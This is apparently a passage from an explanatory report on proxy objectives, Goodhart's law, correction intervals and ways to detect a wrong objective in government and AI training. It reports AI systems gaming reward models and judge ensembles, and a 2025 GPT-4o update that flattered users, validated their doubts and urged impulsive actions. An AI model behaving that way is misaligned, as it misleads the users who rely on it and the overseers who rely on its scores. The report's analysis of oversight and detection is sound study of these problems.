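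When the starting state is (2, 4), the theorem selects happiness as the proxy. As the optimiser trades beauty for happiness, utility rises from 6 to 6.64 at (3.32, 3.32), then falls back to 6 at (4, 2). Every state in between is better than the start, so the proxy is reliable until happiness reaches 4.

Proposition 4 adds time. If the system can change the state of the world by at most ε per unit of time, each period of length δ is guaranteed to bring an improvement as long as

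ε × δ < r

where r is the distance from the present state within which the proxy is reliable. In the example, (4, 2) is 2.83 units from (2, 4) in a straight line. An optimiser that moves at most 0.5 units a year can therefore run for about 5.6 years before anyone needs to change its proxy, and one that moves twice as fast can run for about 2.8. The limit ε covers movement in every attribute, including those that nobody measures.

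The person can repeat this procedure until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes all have the same sensitivity, but the reliable distance shrinks as the state improves. From (3.2, 3.43) it is only 0.33, so the slower optimiser would need a new proxy within eight months. By then only 0.01 of utility is left to gain, so the sensible choice is to switch the system off.

### Reaching the best state

Proposition 4 guarantees improvement but not the best result, whereas the procedure in Proposition 5 converges on the best state. In each interval, the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others exactly constant. The table applies this procedure to the company that ranks online posts, assuming that the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100 and that the system finishes each round before the next intervention.

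| Round and attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1: revenue, well-being | 5.24 | 3 | 6 | 5.24 | 19.49 |
| 2: engagement, diversity | 5.24 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.97 |
| 3: revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.99 |
| 4: diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The procedure reaches the best state after four corrections, whereas the fixed proxy of revenue and engagement ended at 14.1. But the procedure needs community well-being in the first round, and the company left that out of its proxy because it was hard to measure.

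Neth makes a general version of this objection. Since any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, someone must be able to measure them all. Ranking the sensitivities also requires a measure of true utility, and people use proxies because they lack one. Keeping unmentioned attributes constant is also hard if nobody can observe them. Finally, Proposition 5 assumes Compactness, which he had already rejected as too strong.

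This objection can be partly answered. A company could run a careful survey of well-being once a year even if it could not score every post for well-being, and that is enough for a yearly correction. The person correcting the objective also doesn't need to know the whole utility function. When the proxy has one attribute, Theorem 3 requires them to judge only which attribute the next pound should go to. They can still judge wrongly, and they cannot choose an attribute that nobody has thought of.

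### What an inspector sees on a fixed date

The sensitivities are equal at (3, 3), so Theorem 3 does not support using any proxy there. Suppose the government maximises happiness anyway, and happiness rises by 0.1 a year. The first gains use spare resources without reducing anything else.

| Year | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5.8 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
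| 10 | 4 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 11 | 4.1 | 1.51 | 5.61 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 12.5 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

An inspector who compares year 10 with year 0 finds that happiness has risen by a third and utility is unchanged. But within the next two and a half years, gaining the last 0.25 of happiness lowers utility by 1.75. If inspections are five years apart, the inspector will find no beauty left at the next one.

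The inspector would do better to compare utility at each review with utility at the one before. Utility was 6.5 in year 5, so the fall to 6 in year 10 would be a warning. The next table shows true utility at each review if the inspector stops the optimiser as soon as utility falls from one review to the next.

| Rise in happiness per year | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Utility when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
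| 0.05 | 6.25 | 6.50 | 6.46 | 6.46 |
| 0.1 | 6.50 | 6.00 | – | 6.00 |
| 0.2 | 6.00 | 4.25 | – | 4.25 |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | – | – | 4.25 |

When the programme runs at 0.2 a year, utility rises and comes back down before the first review, so the inspector finds nothing to object to. At 0.25 a year, all the damage is done by the first review. A review schedule that works for a slow programme can therefore fail completely when the programme runs four times as fast.

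A better inspector would also compare the latest gains in happiness with the beauty lost to achieve them. Around year 10, each small gain in happiness reduces beauty by four times as much, and just before the end by 19 times as much. This ratio provides a warning even when total utility looks normal, but calculating it requires measuring beauty.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a weaker rule that does not require sensitivities. People optimise the best proxy they can devise and stop if true utility begins to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. The rule is not guaranteed to reach the best state, or even to improve on the starting point, since utility may fall immediately. Neth thinks the rule is plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions may keep a failing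 programme going. For an AI system, people must also be able to switch it off.

A delay in the evidence does much the same harm as a longer correction interval. In the example, someone who watched utility continuously would stop at the peak of 6.58. If the effects of each year's decisions took six years to become visible, as they might if the unmeasured attribute were soil quality or children's health, people would stop too late. At a rate of 0.1 a year, they would see the first fall shortly before year 12 and stop when actual utility was about 5.04. The visible figure would then fall from 6.58 to 5.04 over the next six years, and some people would conclude that stopping had caused the decline.

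Outside events can cause the rule to err in both directions. If a storm lowers utility by 1 in year 3, the rule stops a programme that was still doing good. If an unrelated medical advance adds 1 between years 5 and 10, measured utility rises from 6.5 to 7 and the programme continues, although its own contribution has begun to shrink. Neth thinks it is unwise to rely on outside events to limit the harm. To apply his rule, officials need an estimate of what would have happened without the programme (see "Detecting that an objective is wrong").

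*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tests a rule for stopping optimisation before any decline in the true reward appears. The paper treats the proxy and the true reward as directions, and assumes that the designer can put an upper limit, θ, on the angle between them. The system stops when the proxy gain per unit of change in its behaviour drops below sin θ times the highest possible rate.

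The same geometry applies to happiness and beauty. The proxy points along the happiness axis and true utility points halfway between the two axes, so the angle between them is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. While spare resources last, each unit of movement adds one unit of happiness. When they run out at (3.58, 3), the rate falls to 0.55 and the rule stops the optimiser at the peak of true utility. If the designer had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 10°, the optimiser would have continued to (4.09, 1.58), where true utility is 5.67.

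In simulated tasks such as crossing a grid, Karwowski and colleagues found that unrestricted optimisation of the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of experiments. Their rule prevented every such decline, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task, because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle θ could fall. That loss may be acceptable where a decline would be permanent, but the designer has to know θ, and the rule no longer guarantees against a decline if she sets it too low.

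### Correcting the proxy without undoing the damage

Developers already replace the proxy repeatedly when they collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. In each round, the current system answered 1,000 requests, a large gold reward model judged the answers in place of human raters, and a new proxy reward model learned from those judgements. The system was then optimised against that proxy.

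Overoptimisation shrank each round but had not disappeared by the fourth, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three. Training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting from the original system each time was also much safer than continuing from the last one. Systems that continued overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, even though their reward models had been retrained. Wolf and colleagues used small models and an artificial judge, so the number of useful rounds may differ elsewhere.

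Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's efficient optimiser can always undo its trade-offs once someone corrects the proxy. These experiments suggest that an AI system may not be able to, and that the developer should keep a copy of the earlier version. A government cannot restore an earlier version of a city, so it has more reason to correct its objective before the decline begins.

More frequent reviews also achieve little if every review uses the same flawed test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that propose changes to themselves, with an automatic check that accepts or rejects each one. It proves that every change in a series can raise the score on a limited check while lowering the true score. The proof constructs one such series and does not show how common they are, but it does show that many small approved changes are not guaranteed to add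 up to an improvement.

### Intervals in government and AI development

Formal opportunities for correction range from months to a decade.

| Opportunity to correct | Usual interval |
|---|---|
| New models from the leading AI developers in 2026 | A few months, sometimes less |
| Elections to the US House of Representatives | 2 years |
| British general elections | At most about 5 years |
| Reviews of US national air-quality standards under the Clean Air Act | 5 years |
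| Reviews of US rules that significantly affect many small businesses, under the Regulatory Flexibility Act | Within 10 years |

A scheduled review or a new model release is an opportunity to correct an objective, but the correction may not happen. The EPA has often missed its five-year review deadline, and a new AI model may be trained with the same reward model as the old one.

Proposition 4 concerns how far a system travels between corrections, not how many months pass, so AI developers may have less of an advantage than they appear to. Measured in training steps, the interval between a developer's corrections can be very short or very long. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score rose and fell within a single training run, so a developer who checked only the finished model would discover the fall after it had happened. Wolf and colleagues measured their systems every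 300 steps in runs of 6,000 steps, which gave them 20 chances per run to notice a problem.

The same question applies on a smaller scale to AI systems already in use. METR's estimates suggest that some can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person hours. A manager who checks only the finished work would miss the choices the system made along the way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may be unable to oversee systems that act at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on them.

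Automation can shorten the safe interval between reviews in government as well. Suppose a planning authority's formula is reliable for about 400 decisions, after which the easy sites are gone and the formula begins to favour harmful ones. At 40 decisions a year, a review every five years comes after 200 decisions, well within the limit. If software lets the authority make 400 decisions a year, the same formula needs a review every year, and the old timetable would allow 2,000 decisions between reviews. The authority could avoid the problem by scheduling reviews after a set number of decisions instead of years.

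Reviewers can only work so fast, so sometimes the system has to wait for them. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that chooses a software component and builds on it before a developer reviews the choice. Changing the component by then may mean redoing much of the work. They suggest pausing the system before consequential choices take effect, or delaying later steps until a person has finished the review. They also warn that a review can come too early, when there is too little information to judge. They set out a research plan and do not test whether pausing helps.

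Pausing for approval before every action would remove much of the benefit of automation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is, and relaxing this requirement as a system proves reliable. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when a system's irreversible actions, such as financial transactions, would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. While an action awaits approval, the system can limit delays by continuing with tasks that do not depend on it.

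When nobody can correct the objective, the remaining protection is to limit what the system can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a system that pursues a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe with virtually any such objective, because specifying a safe one would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and a system with the right intermediate level of ability produces valuable results. More frequent correction can therefore justify using a more capable system only if the corrections add new information about people's values.

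## Detecting that an objective is wrong

In the example of happiness and beauty, the encoded objective is happiness alone. Its score rises from 3 to 4.25 without showing when true utility begins to fall. Measuring happiness more often or more accurately would only confirm the rise. To discover that beauty is disappearing, someone has to look at beauty or ask people whether they are better off.

A score computed from the encoded objective gives no weight to whatever the objective omits, so detecting that an omission matters requires evidence from outside the objective.

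### Why extra scores are not enough

AI developers often average the scores of several AI judges in the hope that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a mistake all the judges share. They treat each score as the true quality of the answer plus the judge's error. If every judge's error were higher by some amount and the true quality lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same.

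For example, three judges give a long answer 7, 8 and 9, and a short answer 5, 6 and 7. The long answer may be 2 points better, or the answers may be equally good and all three judges may overrate length by 2 points. The scores and the differences between the judges would be the same in both cases.

Disagreement between judges is therefore a poor guide to how wrong their average is. Suppose each judge's error has a part c that all the judges share and an independent part u of its own. With J judges,

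variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

where disagreement is the average squared distance from the panel's mean score. The table uses invented variances for two panels of four judges.

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges trained on the same data | 1 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
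| Judges trained separately | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The judges trained separately disagree ten times as much, but their average is more accurate.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that a developer needs an outside measure of quality or a further assumption about the errors. An outside measure has errors too, and if a developer compares the judges with only one such measure, its random errors can't be distinguished from a mistake that all the judges share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors avoid this problem, and Afrin and Shihab suggest choosing ones that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the answer exactly and a judge that wasn't used in training.

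Public bodies can mistake agreement among experts for evidence that a measure is right. Three consultancies that all value a park from nearby house prices may agree closely, yet all leave out the benefit to visitors who live elsewhere.

### Where outside evidence comes from

The first four sources in the table serve both governments and AI developers. The last two apply only to AI.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | How soon | What it misses |
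|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures kept out of the objective | Surveys, health records and other data that nobody has an incentive to improve | A trend to compare with the score | Months or years in policy, often days in AI | Anything nobody thought to measure |
| Results by group | Outcomes split by income, region or type of request | Groups that do worse than the average | As soon as the outcomes are known | Groups nobody recorded, and errors that affect everyone equally |
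| Direct judgement of a sample | Randomly chosen decisions or answers | An estimate of how many are bad | Days or weeks | Rare harms, and harms the judges cannot see |
| Complaints and appeals | Cases that affected people bring | Individual errors, and sometimes a pattern | Days to years | People who are unaware, unable to complain or content |
| Evaluators not used in training | AI answers, and people or models that had no role in the reward | A second opinion on quality | Hours or days | Errors the evaluator shares with the reward |
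| Disagreement among reward models | AI answers, scored by several reward models | A warning that the scores are unreliable | Immediately, even during training | Errors that all the models share |

The health ministry that ranks hospitals by waiting times could track readmissions separately. If waits shorten while readmissions rise, the ministry has reason to examine follow-up care. Adding measures can reveal more problems, but Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss something that matters if nobody can measure it.

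Averages can hide harm to a minority. A new bus timetable that saves 90% of passengers 5 minutes each and delays the other 10% by 20 minutes each still saves 2.5 minutes on average. Splitting the results by route would reveal the problem. But splitting helps only if the outcome measured is the right one. The hospital software that predicted cost looked fair when researchers compared Black and white patients' costs, and the bias appeared only when they compared health records. Analysts who split results many ways will also find differences that are due to chance. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one.

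Direct judgement works best for common faults. If a fault affects one decision in 100, a reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen decisions has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects one in 1,000, the reviewer has to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Reviewers can also judge the objective itself, as do the juries described under "Futarchy: betting markets that pursue a voted welfare measure".

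Complaints can find rare faults that a sample would miss, because the people affected look for them. Appeals add decision makers who do not have to accept the formula, such as the tribunals in the Robodebt case (see "Correcting public policy between elections"). But a count of complaints is hard to interpret, because officials rarely know what fraction of wrongly treated people complain. If one in 50 does, 40 complaints mean 2,000 errors.

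### Testing reward models against one another

A developer can test a reward model on human judgements that were left out of its training data. This is a weak test of the objective, because optimisation pushes the AI system towards answers unlike those people judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a reward model has to predict existing judgements and also remain reliable on the answers that optimising for high scores will produce.

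*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that a reward model's accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee that it will choose answers reliably. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models on the same judgements, starting from five base models that differed only in the random seed used in *pretraining*, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time in two of the tasks. Disagreement grew as the researchers optimised a system to score well on one of the reward models.

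Rising disagreement among reward models is a useful warning that a system has moved beyond what the human judgements can support. Agreement is weaker evidence that the objective is right, because the models can share the same faults. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models, by averaging or other means, reduced overoptimisation, especially when the models had different pretraining, but some faults remained because all five rewarded them. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became too short, those optimised for general quality became too long, and chatbot answers fell into formulaic layouts. They checked the results with a larger reward model trained on the same judgements and, because it might share the smaller models' errors, with a separate language model that had not been trained on them.

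*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a failure in which the reward was the average opinion of four models: the system being trained and three fixed models from other developers. The reward and the system's accuracy on school mathematics problems both rose at first, but with further training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers could detect the fall in accuracy only because they had the correct answers.

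### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

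OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. For each, staff tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. Training used several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The weights on these signals were part of the encoded objective.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and what it remembered about each user. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

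Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour:

- *Offline evaluations*, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- *A/B tests*, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results with the old one, also looked good. They relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
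- *Expert testers*, who spent time talking to the model, were uneasy. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. Its separate safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users. Employees said the team set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. The investigation also reported that users of the test version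 were more likely to come back daily.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let more users test models before release. In a second account, on 2 May, OpenAI said it would also measure sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. It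 committed to blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even when its metrics looked good.

The favourable A/B tests were weak evidence because they drew on the same source as the new reward signal. A system trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. The main independent evidence came from the testers, although they could not quantify their unease.

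An A/B test also only compares a new version with the old one, which may share the fault. The Decoder reports that the March version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), one of the first signs came that month, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were delighted, so a system that counted complaints would have missed them.

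### What later research found about measuring sycophancy

User ratings are unlikely to expose sycophancy, because people like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of online posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

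In three experiments, 2,405 participants considered a personal conflict and received either a sycophantic reply or one that challenged them. Those who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those whose chatbot was not sycophantic. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again. The comparison with human advice and the questions about repairing the relationship provided evidence that was missing from these ratings.

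Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, because some users are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that accounts for this by first classifying the user's claim, for example as valid, contested or refuted, and then classifying how far the reply endorses it. The grader's verdicts matched human judges' verdicts on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of a further 99.

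They used it to examine three collections of human choices between AI replies. For each collection, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people chose the less agreeable reply from the share in which people chose the more agreeable one.

| Collection | All claims | Refuted claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
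| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Where users most needed correcting, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement far more strongly than HH-RLHF's raters did. A developer who looked only at the first column would miss this and think Chatbot Arena slightly safer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends partly on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

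Tests for sycophancy have faults of their own. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed the field and found that researchers define sycophancy differently and mostly measure it without asking people, which makes their results hard to compare. Results can also depend on small details of wording. SycEval, a test that challenges a model's answer and records whether the model gives way, found that models gave way more often when the objection came before the answer than when it came afterwards. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the early objections always proposed a different answer, while the milder late ones only expressed doubt.

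Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, a late objection that proposes an answer. Proposing an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both objections proposed an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five cases. A developer who relied on the original result might have worked on the wrong problem.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms if serious errors are rare. Suppose 2% of objectives are seriously wrong, and a detector raises an alarm for 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 objectives, it would flag 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, would be real.

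Whether to stop after an alarm depends on the stakes. Stopping is right on average if

18 × harm avoided > 49 × cost of a needless stop

so the harm avoided has to exceed about 2.7 times the cost of stopping for nothing. A planning authority that would lose £100,000 by needlessly pausing its software for a month should pause it if a wrong formula would otherwise do more than about £272,000 of harm. If the authority could withdraw bad permissions cheaply, the harm might fall well short of that, and officials could investigate while the software ran. If builders would already have felled the woods, the harm would last for decades and could easily exceed it.

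The authority has to estimate that harm without using its formula, which may put no value on woodland.

A second detector helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table shows the case where both have the error rates above and officials stop only when both raise an alarm.

| Share of objectives that are wrong | Real alarms, one detector | Harm needed to justify stopping | Real alarms, two detectors | Harm needed to justify stopping |
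|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 27.7 × cost | 39% | 1.5 × cost |
| 2% | 27% | 2.7 × cost | 87% | 0.15 × cost |
| 10% | 67% | 0.5 × cost | 97% | 0.03 × cost |

Waiting for both alarms catches only 81% of the wrong objectives. If the second detector merely repeats the first one's mistakes, the share of alarms that are real does not rise. Nobody has counted how many objectives in use are seriously wrong, so officials should also check whether their decision would change within a plausible range for that number.

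A favourable result is reassuring only if a wrong objective would have been less likely to produce it. Sycophantic models please users, so OpenAI's favourable A/B tests should have done little to offset testers' unease about its ChatGPT update. Delaying the update for a few weeks would probably have done little harm compared with what the update could have done to some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. If so, even a fairly unreliable warning was worth acting on.

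### Separating the objective's effects from other causes

Outcomes can get worse for reasons other than a wrong objective. Suppose life satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 6.6 in a region that adopts a new welfare formula, and from 7.0 to 6.7 in a similar region that does not. If the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the formula accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.4-point fall. Assigning the formula to regions at random makes that assumption safer. A policy that starts nationwide on the same day leaves no region for comparison, so a government that wants to measure a policy's effects has reason to introduce it in stages.

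AI developers can run controlled comparisons more easily than policymakers can, but testing one change at a time can miss the effect of a combination. For example, three changes might each add 4 points to a model's sycophancy score and together add 12. A developer who rejects any change that adds more than 5 points would accept all three. Testing every combination of three changes requires eight versions of the model, and ten changes require 1,024. Testing the combined model and then retesting it with each change removed in turn takes fewer tests, but it can also miss interactions.

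Developers also need to know which stage of training caused a fault. The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human preferences, and *ELEPHANT* (2025), which compares AI advice with human advice, found that preference datasets implicitly reward it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that explanation on three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy.

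Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy came from pretraining and from training the models to imitate example answers, so a developer who corrected only the reward model would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

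The evidence is limited because the models were small and one of the tests, SycEval, can give different results depending on wording. When Gupta and colleagues moved SycEval's request for a concise answer from the objection to the original question, one model gave way about 5 percentage points less often and another did not change. Such effects could also distort a comparison between stages. The findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, because a model that is already somewhat sycophantic can become more so when a new reward signal favours agreement.

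### Harm that appears late

OpenAI's A/B tests measured people's immediate responses to the model, but emotional dependence or a damaged friendship may take months to show. Longer tests could detect these harms, though the system may already be in general use by the time the results arrive.

Developers can gain time by giving the system to a small group well before everyone else and monitoring that group. If a harm takes six months to appear, it will show up in a group that starts six months early just as the general release is due. Leading AI developers now release models every few months, so many would be unwilling to wait that long. The results would still be useful for later models trained on the same reward signal.

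Another way to detect a wrong objective is to look for early signs of harm. Cheng and colleagues asked people straight after a conversation whether they would apologise, rather than following their friendships for years. The answer is a plausible sign of what happens later. An early sign is also a proxy, so somebody has to check periodically that it still predicts the harm. Longer-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weigh more heavily, needs the same check, because people who have come to depend on a flattering chatbot may remain satisfied with it.

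### When the detector becomes a target

Goodhart's law also applies to the measure used to detect a wrong objective, once people or AI systems gain from a good result on it. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* sets a demanding standard, under which a measure is safe to reward only if it cannot rise while overall well-being falls. If a ministry began to rank hospitals by readmissions as well as waiting times, managers might be able to improve the readmissions figure by refusing to readmit sick patients, and the measure would then fail this standard.

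A detector is under the most pressure when an AI system is trained against it. A developer might turn a good quality such as empathy into a marking scheme for an AI judge, then train on the judge's marks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 such qualities that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model on marking schemes that emphasised these qualities and on matching schemes that played them down. Emphasising the qualities raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. This effect was modest even though they had looked for troublesome qualities, and qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

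Keeping the detector out of training reduces the selection for faults it misses but does not eliminate it. A developer who discards every version that fails and tries again is still selecting for versions that pass, whether or not they are sound. If a detector catches 90% of faulty versions and the results are independent, a developer who produces ten faulty versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. The developer can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts, using new questions after each failure, and counting earlier failures as evidence against the version that finally passes.

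A statistics office could also keep its survey questions secret and draw them at random from a large pool, so that a department cannot prepare for particular ones. Outsiders cannot check a secret test, but the office could publish each set of questions after using it and write new ones for the next round. It would also help if the people who run the test did not report to those whose budgets or bonuses depend on the result.

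## Checks before an irreversible decision

At a hold point, work stops unless someone decides to continue, even if the planner's formula gives her no reason to wait. This differs from the 2026 case in which AI developers decided to pause training and shelve a model (see "Correcting AI systems between training runs"), because there the work would have continued if no one had decided to stop it.

Whoever sets a hold point has to say what evidence would justify release, who may approve it, and what happens if that person never answers. A busy office will let everything through if silence counts as release, and will block harmless work if silence counts as refusal. The hold point may also need to come well before the irreversible step. In a reservoir scheme, that step is closing the gates, but by then the government has paid for the dam, and few ministers would leave it dry. A hold point before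 anyone signs the building contracts lets the government refuse before it has committed that money.

### Sorting decisions by reversibility

An office that held every decision for review would have little time for other work, so someone first has to identify which decisions are irreversible. The people who propose a project usually know most about how to undo it, but they benefit from calling it reversible. An outside reviewer has less to gain from calling it reversible but also knows less about the project.

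A planner can sort a decision wrongly by holding one that she could have undone or by letting through one that she could not. In the wild valley example, waiting for the biologists' report is worth 106. Farming at once is worth 128 if she can later restore the valley for 20, and 100 if she can never restore it. Waiting therefore loses her 22 if the valley can be restored, and farming at once loses her 6 if it cannot. On these figures, she should wait only if she thinks there is more than a 79% chance that farming is permanent.

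If a discovery would make the wild valley worth 1,500 instead of 150, a needless hold still loses 22, but wrongly letting the farm through loses 546. She should then hold if the chance of permanence is above 4%. Both figures assume that she uses the correct values. A formula that omits medicinal plants would make her too willing to let decisions through.

A fixed list of irreversible acts, such as flooding inhabited land or publishing a model's weights, avoids that calculation. But it misses new kinds of decisions, as well as steps that become permanent only in combination. It also gives departments a reason to relabel a permanent scheme as a pilot. An auditor can test the label by asking who would undo the scheme, with what staff and money, and whether anyone has ever undone a similar one. Auditing a random sample of decisions classified as reversible would show how often the classification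 was wrong.

### How large the omitted value would have to be

A *break-even test* calculates how large an omitted value would have to be to reverse the decision. Officials who cannot put a price on that value may still be able to say whether it exceeds that amount.

In a well-known early example, two power suppliers wanted to build a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River in the north-western United States. In *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) asked how much the undammed canyon would have to be worth in its first year to match the dam, because they could not estimate demand for each of the canyon's uses.

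1. They valued the dam by how much it would save compared with the cheapest alternative, a thermal power station. Thermal power had been getting cheaper by about 4.5% a year for two decades, so the saving would shrink. Allowing for further progress reduced the dam's gross benefits by only 5% to 10%, but it halved the net value, because thermal power already cost nearly as little. With progress of 4% a year and a discount rate of 9%, the dam was worth $13,809,000.
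2. They valued a benefit that grows. Nobody can build a second Hells Canyon, so they expected each visit to become more valuable as incomes rose, by 5% a year in their main case. They also expected visits to increase by 10% a year at first, until the canyon was full after 20 years. On these assumptions, $1 of benefit in the first year had a present value of $172.35.
3. They divided the first figure by the second. The canyon had to be worth at least $80,122 in its first year.

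Krutilla and Cicchetti then used surveys by state wildlife agencies to make a rough estimate of what the dam would destroy. River trips and hunting were worth about $895,000 a year, 11 times the threshold. There was no need to price the lost salmon or the rare geology, because including them could only have strengthened the case for preservation.

The usual comparison, which leaves out the falling cost of thermal power and the rising demand for wild places, would have favoured the dam. By that method, the dam's benefits averaged $2.9 million a year, more than three times the canyon's $895,000.

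Krutilla and Cicchetti varied the discount rate and the growth assumptions, and the threshold never rose above $147,422. But they assumed in every case that the canyon's value would grow quickly. With no growth, $1 a year for ever would be worth $11.11 at a 9% discount rate, which would raise the threshold to $1.24 million and favour the dam. Steady growth of about 2.5% a year would be enough to justify keeping the canyon. The test therefore made the decision depend on whether demand for the wild canyon would grow at least that fast, which is easier to judge than what the canyon is worth.

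The answer also depends on which alternative officials compare with the irreversible choice. In the valley, the formula without medicinal plants values farming at 100 and permanent preservation at 20, so the omitted value would have to exceed 80 to favor preservation. It averages 56, so the farm passes the test. But the planner could also wait for the report. If she thinks there is a 0.4 chance of a discovery, waiting is worthwhile as long as a discovery would make the wild valley worth at least 135. The correct figure is 150, so under this version of the test she would wait.

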